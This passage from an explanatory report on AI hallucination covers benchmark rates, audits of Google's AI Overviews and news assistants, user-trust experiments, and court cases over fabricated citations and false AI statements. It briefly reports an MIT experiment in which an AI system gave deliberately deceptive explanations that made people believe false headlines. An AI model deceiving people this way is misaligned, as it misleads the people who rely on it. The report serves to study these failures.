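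| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The average combines hallucination rates for whole answers in programming with rates for single claims in the other fields. The judge marks a programming answer as a hallucination if it contains even one invented package, function or installation command. Without programming, search lowers the hallucination rate from about 71% to 31% for Opus 4.5, and from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2.

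Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines. It helped less with legal questions, where GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search. Two of the specialised legal systems that Das and colleagues tested did far better, but they drew on a fixed collection of law and wrote much shorter answers.

Fan and colleagues also report reference failures and content failures separately for the research questions. The judge's rules treat the content as unsupported whenever the reference fails, so the second column below shows the published content failures minus the reference failures. This is the share of claims that cite a real work that doesn't support them.

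| Model | Reference failure | Real work, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 45.2% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. But the share of GPT-5.2's claims that misreported a real work hardly changed, partly because search led it to cite more real works. Among claims with a sound reference, the share that misreported the work fell from 64% to 48% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5. To explain the difference, the researchers point to PDFs, the main format for many papers, which the models couldn't open from their search results. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedic pages that it could read. Some of Opus 4.5's advantage may therefore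 come from choosing sources that were easier to report correctly.

In the three fields with citations, error rates rose as the conversation went on. Between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer to a research question appeared again in a later answer, which fits the evidence that models build on their own mistakes. In programming, the error rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions narrowed to a single function or bug.

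A separate set of 350 short questions covered both obscure works and invented ones. Models often declined to answer questions about a paper or artwork that didn't exist, but they tended to guess about real ones that few people had written about. This is consistent with the research on familiar names.

The newest models in HalluHard came out in December 2025, so its rates are a year old. They were already falling quickly. GPT-5 averaged 71.8% without reasoning or search, and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months later, averaged 58.8%.

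### The figures laboratories publish

The 1% figure comes from OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5. AI companies use system cards to publish test results for their models. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 models got down to about that rate without web search on LongFact, the question set that Wei and colleagues introduced with SAFE.

The gap between 1% and HalluHard's 72% comes mostly from what each test asks for. LongFact covers topics that are extensively documented online, while HalluHard asks for niche details. The tests also differ in what counts as support. SAFE accepts evidence from any source its searches find, but HalluHard requires the cited work itself to support the claim, so a model that describes a real finding and credits it to the wrong paper would pass under SAFE and fail under HalluHard. People who ask about a well-known subject and don't need citations can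 expect a rate closer to 1%. A lawyer or researcher who needs a source for every sentence should expect one closer to 72%, at least from models of that generation used without search.

More recent results from agents that look things up, such as Kimi K3 in *AgenticFinBench*, are much better than those in *HalluHard*. But *AgenticFinBench* didn't require agents to match each claim to the right citation.

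### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Tests such as HalluHard query a model directly, whereas an audit of a product collects what users see, including the effects of the company's own search system and instructions. Xu and colleagues, who are academics, and Oumi, an AI startup, audited AI Overviews within a few months of each other. Oumi did its analysis at the request of The New York Times.

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi |
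|---|---|---|
| When | March and April 2026 | October 2025 and February 2026 |
| Searches | 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 produced an overview | 4,326 SimpleQA questions |
| Evidence | Full text of the cited pages, except social media | The passages that Google's links pointed to |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi++, Oumi's own model |
| Unsupported claims | 11.0% of 98,020 | About a third |
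| Overviews with every claim supported | 41.9% | 39% were fully supported and also correct |

More than half of the overviews in the academic audit were about sport or entertainment, where recent news stories usually contain the answer, whereas SimpleQA consists of questions about facts such as the year a musician joined a hall of fame. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, SimpleQA's makers kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, and they designed it for models without web access. When a search finds little about an obscure subject, the overview has more gaps to fill.

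The evidence differed too. Many of Google's citations link to a particular passage within a page. Oumi gave its judge only those passages, along with the page titles and addresses, and left out overviews with any other kind of citation. If an overview took a date from two paragraphs further down, Oumi would count it as unsupported, but Xu and colleagues would find it. Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may have read more of the page than the linked passage. For a user willing to read the whole page, the academic method is fairer to Google. It is also lenient in one respect, because it accepts support from any page the overview cites, even if the link beside the sentence leads somewhere else. (Matching each link to its own sentence is a separate measurement, which belongs with citation methods.)

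The judges may also have counted different units. Oumi describes checking each sentence, though it reports its results as claims, while Xu and colleagues split sentences into single facts. If a sentence contains three facts, each with an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, there is a 30% chance that at least one is unsupported. That alone could account for most of the gap, although errors often occur together in the same sentence, which would reduce the effect. The two audits also treated loose support differently. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported even if a page backed it only in vaguer terms, which applied to 4.4% of claims. HallOumi++ has separate labels for inference, embellishment and common knowledge, and Oumi doesn't explain which of these it counted as support.

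The two results are surprisingly close for whole overviews. About 42% of the overviews in the academic audit were fully supported, as were 44% of the correct overviews in Oumi's February test. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, but the figures suggest that users in both samples had less than a 50% chance of getting an overview with no unsupported claims, whichever claim-level figure is more accurate.

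### How firm the 11% is

In the academic audit, 7.0% of claims were missing from the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% had sources that disagreed with each other. Some of these are measurement errors, because Xu and colleagues couldn't read Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, which supply about 14% of Google's citations. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cite them, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%.

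Live data caused more false alarms. Only 48% of claims about climate topics counted as supported, because many were weather forecasts. Google had taken the forecast temperatures from a live feed, and the cited weather pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%, though that category had only 74 overviews.

Human annotators checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 98. In the other two, the judge had been too generous. The sample had 20 verdicts for each label, so it tested the rarer labels properly, though 20 is still a small number. A rate between 5% and 11% is a reasonable estimate for trending searches. It doesn't apply to obscure questions, where Oumi's results suggest a higher rate.

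### More accurate answers with weaker support

Between Oumi's two rounds, Google moved AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, and the share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers whose links didn't completely support them also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated copy of the Times article. By these figures, the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%.

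Oumi used the same questions and method in both rounds, so most of the method's biases should affect both figures. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than either figure alone. However, the drop may not mean that the model invented more. Measured support would also fall if Gemini 3 wrote longer overviews or drew more on parts of the page outside the linked passage.

Google's AI overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook post that didn't give a date, a travel blog that was inexact, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A reader could have followed all three links and still not known which year was right.

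Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Wrong answers in SimpleQA affect the study's accuracy figures but have little effect on its support figures, because the support check compares an overview with its links and doesn't use the answer key. Oumi also says that Gemini's scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of its scores on a corrected version that Google prefers. The second objection is stronger, because Oumi's questions are unusually obscure and its one-third figure can't be generalized to ordinary searches. Google's own tests found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked without search, and the company said that AI Overviews were more accurate than that.

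Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. In its account of the study, it promotes a platform for building models like HallOumi, offers free credits to new customers, and calls half of AI Overviews untrustworthy in a headline. The company hasn't released HallOumi++, so outsiders can't rerun the check. Oumi checked the support verdicts by hand on a sample of 25 accurate overviews and reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives. The result may still be right, but the academic audit, which has published code and data, deserves more weight on how common unsupported claims are.

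### What journalists found in news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the largest audit in which people, rather than judge models, checked the answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and handling of opinion.

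The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), applies the word "misrepresent" to the whole 45%. That is too broad, since the group could include accurate answers that had no link or too little context. The 45% is also a share of whole answers, so it isn't comparable with a rate per claim.

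| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers, so Gemini's facts were about as accurate as the others'. Gemini differed in its sourcing. Of its answers, 42% linked to no specific page, and 54% made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links to other outlets. The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini followed this request only in its wording. Gemini may do better when users don't make such a request.

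Some errors came from outdated information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT's answer to the Finnish broadcaster Yle still named him as pope. It cited the Wikipedia page about Yle for the details of his election in 2013. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant errors in the quotes. A BBC article quoted a union leader as saying that her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The meaning is close, but the source doesn't support the claim that she used those words.

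The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Among BBC answers, the share with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, even though the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones. The samples were small (362 and 237 answers), and the questions weren't identical. The assistants have also changed since mid-2025, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o.

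A newer project by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asks chatbots the same questions every day. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which covers the first ten weeks, fact-checkers marked several chatbots' answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive political topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated policies as current, or gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. A claim-by-claim check can miss the second error if the cited page states the rule correctly for the place it covers.

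## Why readers believe unsupported statements, and the harm that follows

An unsupported statement harms people only if a reader sees it, finds it credible, fails to check it and acts on it. According to Analysis Group (2026), an economic consultancy, a review by three researchers found that studies of AI users often conflate scepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (using it in a decision). Yet a warning label might make readers more sceptical without leading any of them to open a source.

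A simple formula connects the steps for someone who has read a false statement:

P(act) = P(believe) × P(not check | believe) × P(act | believe and not check)

The bar means "given". The formula assumes that a check always exposes the error and that nobody acts on a statement they disbelieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of readers believe a false drug dose, 90% of the believers don't check it, and half of those who don't check it act on it. Then 36% of all readers act on the false dose. Doubling the share of believers who check, from 10% to 20%, lowers the result only to 32%. Halving the share of readers who believe the dose, from 80% to 40%, lowers it to 18%. So when few people check, the number who act on a false statement depends heavily on what makes it credible.

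### What makes a false statement credible

A chatbot's conversational style affects how much people believe it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a prepared list and received false information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant was highly conversational in half of the experimental conditions and less so in the rest. Participants found the false information more credible when it came from the more conversational assistant.

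Liao and Sundar explain this through the "negative machine heuristic", an assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. People are less likely to apply this assumption when a machine replies conversationally. By this explanation, the participants became less doubtful because of the conversational style, which has no bearing on whether ginger treats cancer.

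*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that a warm style made people agree more with a chatbot's incorrect answers, even though they could use fact-checking tools.

Explanations also make answers more convincing. Steyvers and colleagues compared users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. They found that users overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's default explanation, according to the summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The share of wrong facts in GPT-4o's biographies rose with length, so a reader who takes length as a sign of knowledge may become more confident as the text becomes less accurate.

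In a study by Kim and colleagues, summarised in the same paper, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. A language model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a correct one, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

In an experiment at the MIT Media Lab, nearly 600 people judged whether news headlines were true, then received feedback from an AI system. Deceptive explanations made people believe false headlines more than they did without AI, and could be more persuasive than accurate explanations. The deceptive feedback was deliberate, so the result doesn't measure the effect of ordinary assistants. However, models can also produce false explanations without being instructed to deceive, as GPT-4 did when it supported a wrong answer about a prime number with a false factorisation.

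Expertise doesn't fully protect readers. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which well-structured abstracts of fabricated research convinced acute care doctors to act on them. Doctors learn to read abstracts quickly and usually rely on peer review to remove bad data. A language model can produce an abstract with the familiar structure for a study that doesn't exist.

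### Whether citations make people trust an answer

Citations should let readers judge an answer by its sources, but they can also raise trust among people who never look at the sources. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In March 2024, 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations per answer.

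The researchers found the relevant citations by searching Google for web pages related to the finished answer. Other participants got random links from earlier participants' questions, so a question about the distance to the Moon might come with a link about cooking.

Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. One citation raised trust about as much as five. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did, but they still raised it overall.

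The effect was small. The published statistics imply that the number of citations accounted for about 0.7% of the variation in trust ratings. Answers without citations already averaged about 7.7 out of 10, which left limited room for citations to raise trust. The analysis also treated about 3,040 ratings as separate observations, although each participant gave ten of them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The experiment is reasonable evidence that citations can raise trust without anyone reading them, but not that adding citations will persuade most readers.

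Kim and colleagues found that sources had a more useful effect, reducing people's reliance on incorrect answers. The two results are compatible because one study measured how much people said they trusted an answer, and the other measured whether they relied on it. A reader may find an answer with links more trustworthy at first, then reject it after reading a page that contradicts it, so the benefit depends on someone reading the page.

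Links in AI answers can also damage the reputation of the linked sites. *AI and Hallucinations*, from heise, describes BBC research in which people blamed both the chatbot and the linked sources for incorrect information, even when the sources had nothing to do with the error. In the same research, more than a third of UK adults, and half of those under 35, said they would fully trust AI.

### How seldom people check

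Participants in the citation experiment could hover the mouse over a citation to see its web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10%. About 58% of the people who saw citations checked none in ten answers. Hovering can expose a link to an obviously irrelevant site, but it can't show whether a page about the right subject supports the statement.

People who checked a citation tended to give the answer a lower trust rating. Ding and colleagues had predicted this because they define trust partly as a willingness not to monitor. Their data can't show whether doubt led people to check, checking led them to doubt, or both. If doubt usually comes first, readers are least likely to check the errors they find most convincing.

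Clicks are rarer still in everyday searches. The Pew Research Center collected browsing records from 900 American adults in March 2025, and they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on about 1% of their visits to results pages that had one. On the other visits, some people may have checked an ordinary result instead, and many had probably asked about something that didn't matter much. But if a summary's links don't support one of its claims, very few readers will find out by clicking them.

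A more convenient way to check answers can considerably raise the rate at which users do so. Liao and Sundar gave participants one of four versions of their health assistant. One version had no verification tool, and another had only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. The other two had a button that let users check whether evidence backed the answer. Clicking it was optional in one version and required before continuing in the other.

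McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that nearly half of the participants used the check when they had the option. Only people who clicked a button became less trusting, and the warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Those who clicked the optional button may have been more doubtful to begin with, so comparing them with people who didn't click may overstate the effect of checking.

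The contrast between half and 1% probably reflects differences in effort as well as motivation. The button gave a verdict beside the answer, whereas an AI Overview offers only links and doesn't show which sentence most needs checking. Participants also believed they were testing a health assistant, which gave them a reason to look for faults.

Yazan and colleagues found that the decision to verify depended on characteristics of the user. Some people always checked and others never did, so an average hides much of the variation. For someone who never checks, a longer answer contains more claims to accept. The study also found that people who consulted additional AI sources gave more accurate answers. This correlation may exist because careful people both consult more sources and make fewer mistakes.

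People don't always change their habits after encountering an error. In the survey in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that experiencing hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small decrease, and 31% a significant loss. Only six people, or 3%, expressed unrestricted trust. Many said that they trusted a model less when more depended on the answer, and one said they would "never trust ChatGPT" on important questions outside their own knowledge. These answers are self-reported, and people's behaviour in experiments only partly matches them.

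### What people do with wrong advice

The most direct evidence on wrong advice comes from five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). The researchers asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. Some also had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong.

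The researchers deliberately gave participants bad advice because, when an assistant is usually right, an experiment can't easily distinguish sensible delegation from misplaced trust. Following bad advice has no benefit, although participants did not know the advice was bad.

In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult the model. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for those with it, the largest difference in the series.

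The later experiments added payments for some participants, who earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the third study below, the advice appeared automatically, much as an AI Overview does.

| Study | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
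| Study 2 (advice on request) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 (advice on request) | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 (payment reminder at each question) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 (payment reminder at each question) | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (advice appears automatically) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 (advice appears automatically) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

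The table also implies how often people gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In Study 4 without payment, participants were wrong on about 38% of the questions if they saw no advice and about 92% if they saw it. With payment, the figures were about 34% and 79%. Most of the additional errors came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know, but some came from people who would have been right.

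Study 2 also asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for those with it. People without AI declined to answer more often and probably rated those responses low, but this can explain only a little of the difference. Even if every declined response had been rated zero, the average for their other answers would have been about 36.

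Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Study 3, they requested advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.3 when it wasn't, and they answered more questions correctly when paid. This fits users' claims that they trust AI less when the outcome matters, although ten cents is a very small stake. Contrary to their prediction, Marcoccia and colleagues found no evidence in any of the three studies that AI weakened the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline.

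In an earlier series of experiments, Shaw and Nave of the Wharton business school secretly varied whether an AI assistant was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure eliminated the effect. Participants accepted wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Unlike the film questions, these experiments didn't record whether people would have preferred to say "I don't know".

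Researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading a human-written one. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that the AI hallucinated 60% of the time when the researchers asked it about the products. These findings don't establish that false statements caused the purchases, since a summary can persuade through what it emphasises.

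We can't infer from these experiments how often people accept false statements in daily life. Few people have a reason to care about a hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and someone asking about their own medication may be far more careful. But daily users have often had many correct answers from the same assistant, which may make them less careful. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

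Most of the answers were also short. Ding and colleagues limited theirs to three sentences, and Marcoccia and colleagues told the model to answer briefly. A research agent's report may contain one false claim among fifty sound ones. The sound claims could make the false one more credible, and the reader would have much more text to check, so results from short answers may understate the problem.

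### Harm in courts, medicine and business

Harm is easiest to document in court because an opposing lawyer or a judge will often look up the cases in a filing. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and submitted several judicial decisions that didn't exist. He had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. The reply was yes, but a model's answer about its own earlier answer is not an independent source. The court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

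Such cases are now common. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, puts the number of court cases with sanctions at over 2,000. That figure comes from a newsletter, not a court register, so it is better evidence of the scale than of the exact total. Besides the sanctions, courts and opponents lose time looking for nonexistent cases, and clients suffer when their arguments lose their legal basis. Filings that cite real cases that don't support the argument are harder to detect, so any count probably misses many of them.

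In medicine, much of the evidence is about users' exposure to errors. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* describes a test with 250 health prompts, in which researchers rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition. They consistently sounded confident and declined to answer only twice.

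Chatbots were particularly weak at providing references in a health test reported in Machine Learning for Science (2026). When researchers asked for ten scientific references at a time, the median completeness score was 40%, and none of 25 attempts produced a fully accurate list. Some references had the wrong authors or broken links, and others were for papers that didn't exist. A patient who sees a neat list of journal articles has little reason to suspect these errors.

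No patient followed the advice in these tests, so the tests can't measure how many people such answers injure. A bad answer about nutrition may lead only to a wasted purchase. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a framework for studying hallucinations, notes that OpenAI's Whisper, a speech transcription system, inserted fabricated content into transcripts of medical conversations. These errors likewise may not cause injury, since a false line in a transcript injures a patient only if it changes their treatment.

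In 2025, American doctors described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't establish exactly what answer ChatGPT had given him or whether he had misunderstood it. Individual cases often have this problem, because proving that an unsupported statement caused an injury requires the original answer and evidence of how the patient used it.

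False statements about people and firms can harm those who have never used the system. If a search summary wrongly associates a company with fraud, customers may go elsewhere without telling the company why. The company can't prevent this by checking AI answers more carefully, because it is other people who read and believe the false statement. The lost sales are also hard to prove, which is one reason such disputes often concern removal of the statement rather than compensation.

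Professional reports bring unsupported statements to readers who may not know AI was involved. In 2025 Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government for a report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, June 2026) reported a similar problem at KPMG, another of the largest consultancies. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, warned that hallucinated citations were increasing.

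The Deloitte refund is a documented loss, but the wider harm from such reports is unclear. A government might base a policy on an invented study, but it might have made the same decision without it. Organisations also pay to prevent harm. Hetzscholdt cites an estimate of $186 per employee per month for checking and redoing faulty AI work.

### Who is responsible

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled that Google was directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews (case 26 O 869/26). For certain searches, the overviews had associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. One overview began by confirming that a company was "known for dubious business practices". According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court concluded that the system had confused the publishers with companies whose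 practices really were dubious. None of the linked pages made the connection.

German law gives search engines some protection from liability for other people's content. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a search engine that only lists links is an indirect interferer, which becomes liable once someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court treated Google as a direct interferer because an AI Overview rewrites its sources into a new text and adds claims they don't contain. Search engines are usually protected because people couldn't use the internet without them. The court rejected this reason for AI Overviews because ordinary search results already meet that need and an overview is an additional feature.

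Google argued that users could check the linked sources and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this defence. It said that a person who publishes a false statement doesn't usually escape liability just because readers could disprove it with further research. It also found that the overview made sense by itself and gave no sign that its content might be unreliable. The court compared it to a newspaper teaser, for which a publisher is liable even if readers never open the full article. It added that Google's argument would greatly reduce the value of overviews, since a summary that everyone regarded as unreliable would be of little use.

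The court was also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have no effective remedy. They couldn't sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the accusations. Only Google could compare its summaries with the underlying pages before displaying them. The accusations counted as Google's own statements partly because they didn't appear in the linked pages, so the court's reasoning concerns whether sources support a statement as well as whether it is true.

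The ruling, an interim injunction, orders Google to stop making the claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs, but doesn't award damages. Google replied that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews were accurate, repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify", and said it would appeal. The ruling was not yet final when *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported on it on 12 June.

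Other German courts have reached similar conclusions on different legal grounds. Vetrugno lists a Frankfurt ruling from September 2025 that accepted liability for AI overviews in principle under competition law, and a Hamburg ruling from the same month that applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. In May 2026 a higher court in Hamm relied on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That appeal is more likely than the Munich case to set a national precedent, because the Munich case is an interim proceeding, which can't reach that court under German law.

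*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal case, concerned a user who had relied on a chatbot's false answer. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read the page and that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

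The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. The Munich court took a similar position on checking, although its facts were more favourable to the user. Moffatt could have found the correct rule with one click. Readers who opened the links in the Munich overviews would have found no accusation against the publishers, but that would not have proved the accusation false.

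A court in the US state of Georgia gave more weight to warnings and to what the reader believed. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that the claim was untrue and never published it. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned users that it could be wrong and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. If other courts follow this approach, a visible warning could reduce a company's liability, even though the warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment did not make people less trusting.

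## Retrieving sources and citing them

A warning icon does not remove unsupported claims. Most search engines and assistants try to reduce such claims by retrieving documents, writing answers from them and linking sentences to them. But a system can lose the connection between a claim and its source at any point between the question and the finished answer.

### From question to cited answer

A system with a search tool rarely searches for the user's exact words. If someone asks how much older the Forth Bridge is than the road bridge beside it, the system may search for each opening date separately. Zhao and colleagues' survey of attribution techniques describes other ways to refine a query. SmartBook adds keywords that limit the results to recent pages, such as those from the past two weeks. HyDE has a model write an imaginary document that answers the question, then searches for real documents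 that resemble it.

The retriever then scores the passages in its collection. Keyword methods give higher scores to passages that share the query's rarer words. Dense retrieval turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can match "opened" with "inaugurated", but it can also return a page about the wrong bridge, because pages about neighbouring bridges have similar meanings.

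Next, the system decides which passages to show the model. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a test of cited answers that uses three sets of questions. On ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions, the five highest-ranked passages contained only 56.8% of the answers the questions called for. The ChatGPT of early 2023 had room for only five passages of 100 words. Current models can take in far more text, but extra passages help only if the model uses them. A version of ChatGPT with a larger input limit did no better with 20 passages than with five, while GPT-4 improved slightly.

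How much of each source the model is given also affects how well its citations support its claims. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model on a laptop write cited briefs on 63 research questions from a collection of 1,062 documents. When the model was given 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, the share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 45% to 58%. The share was also 58% when Chaganti skipped the search and gave the model the right papers. With ordinary retrieval, the model cited only about 40% of the papers it should have, however much of each one it was given, because the retriever had found fewer than half of them.

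To get citations, the system usually numbers the selected passages, places them in the model's input and tells the model to end each sentence with the numbers of the passages that support it. The model predicts these numbers like any other token, and the basic procedure doesn't separately check each sentence against the passages it cites.

### Citation recall and citation precision

The academic audit of AI Overviews accepted support from any page an overview cited. Citation metrics are stricter because they check each sentence against its own links. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2026) reviews 134 papers and examines 300 evaluation metrics, but many studies use the two from ALCE.

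Let s be a sentence and C the set of passages it cites. An entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, computes φ(C, s). The value is 1 if the passages in C together support the whole sentence, and 0 if they don't.

- **Citation recall:** a sentence scores 1 if it cites at least one passage and φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.
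- **Citation precision:** each citation scores 1 or 0, and the answer's precision is the average over its citations. A citation scores 0 if its sentence has a recall of 0. It also scores 0 if it is irrelevant, meaning that the passage can't support the sentence alone and the remaining citations support it without that passage.

An invented answer about the Forth Bridge has three sentences and five citations.

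| Sentence | What it cites | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Forth Bridge carries trains across the Firth of Forth. | A, which states this, and B, about seabirds | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| UNESCO made it a World Heritage Site in 2015. | C, a page about the bridge that doesn't mention UNESCO | 0 | C: 0 |
| It opened 74 years before the Forth Road Bridge. | D, which gives 1890 for one bridge, and E, which gives 1964 for the other | 1 | D: 1, E: 1 |

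Two of the three sentences have full support, so citation recall is 2/3, or 67%. The UNESCO sentence scores 0 even though it is true. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. Passage B is irrelevant because it can't support its sentence alone and A can. Passage D can't support its sentence alone either, but it counts because E isn't enough without it.

Citation recall is different from claim recall. An answer of one well-cited sentence has perfect citation recall even if it leaves out everything the reader asked for. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top retrieved passage and citing it, so their benchmark, ALCE, scores correctness and fluency separately.

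The entailment model agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. It doesn't detect partial support, so it can reject a useful citation that backs only half of a sentence. The scores also become less reliable when a system uses them to choose its answers. When Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall, that score rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, while recall as judged by human annotators rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%.

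### Choosing sources during, after or before writing

In the 2023 tests, ChatGPT cited numbered passages as it wrote. Its citation recall was 73.6% on ASQA and 51.1% on ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions that need longer explanations.

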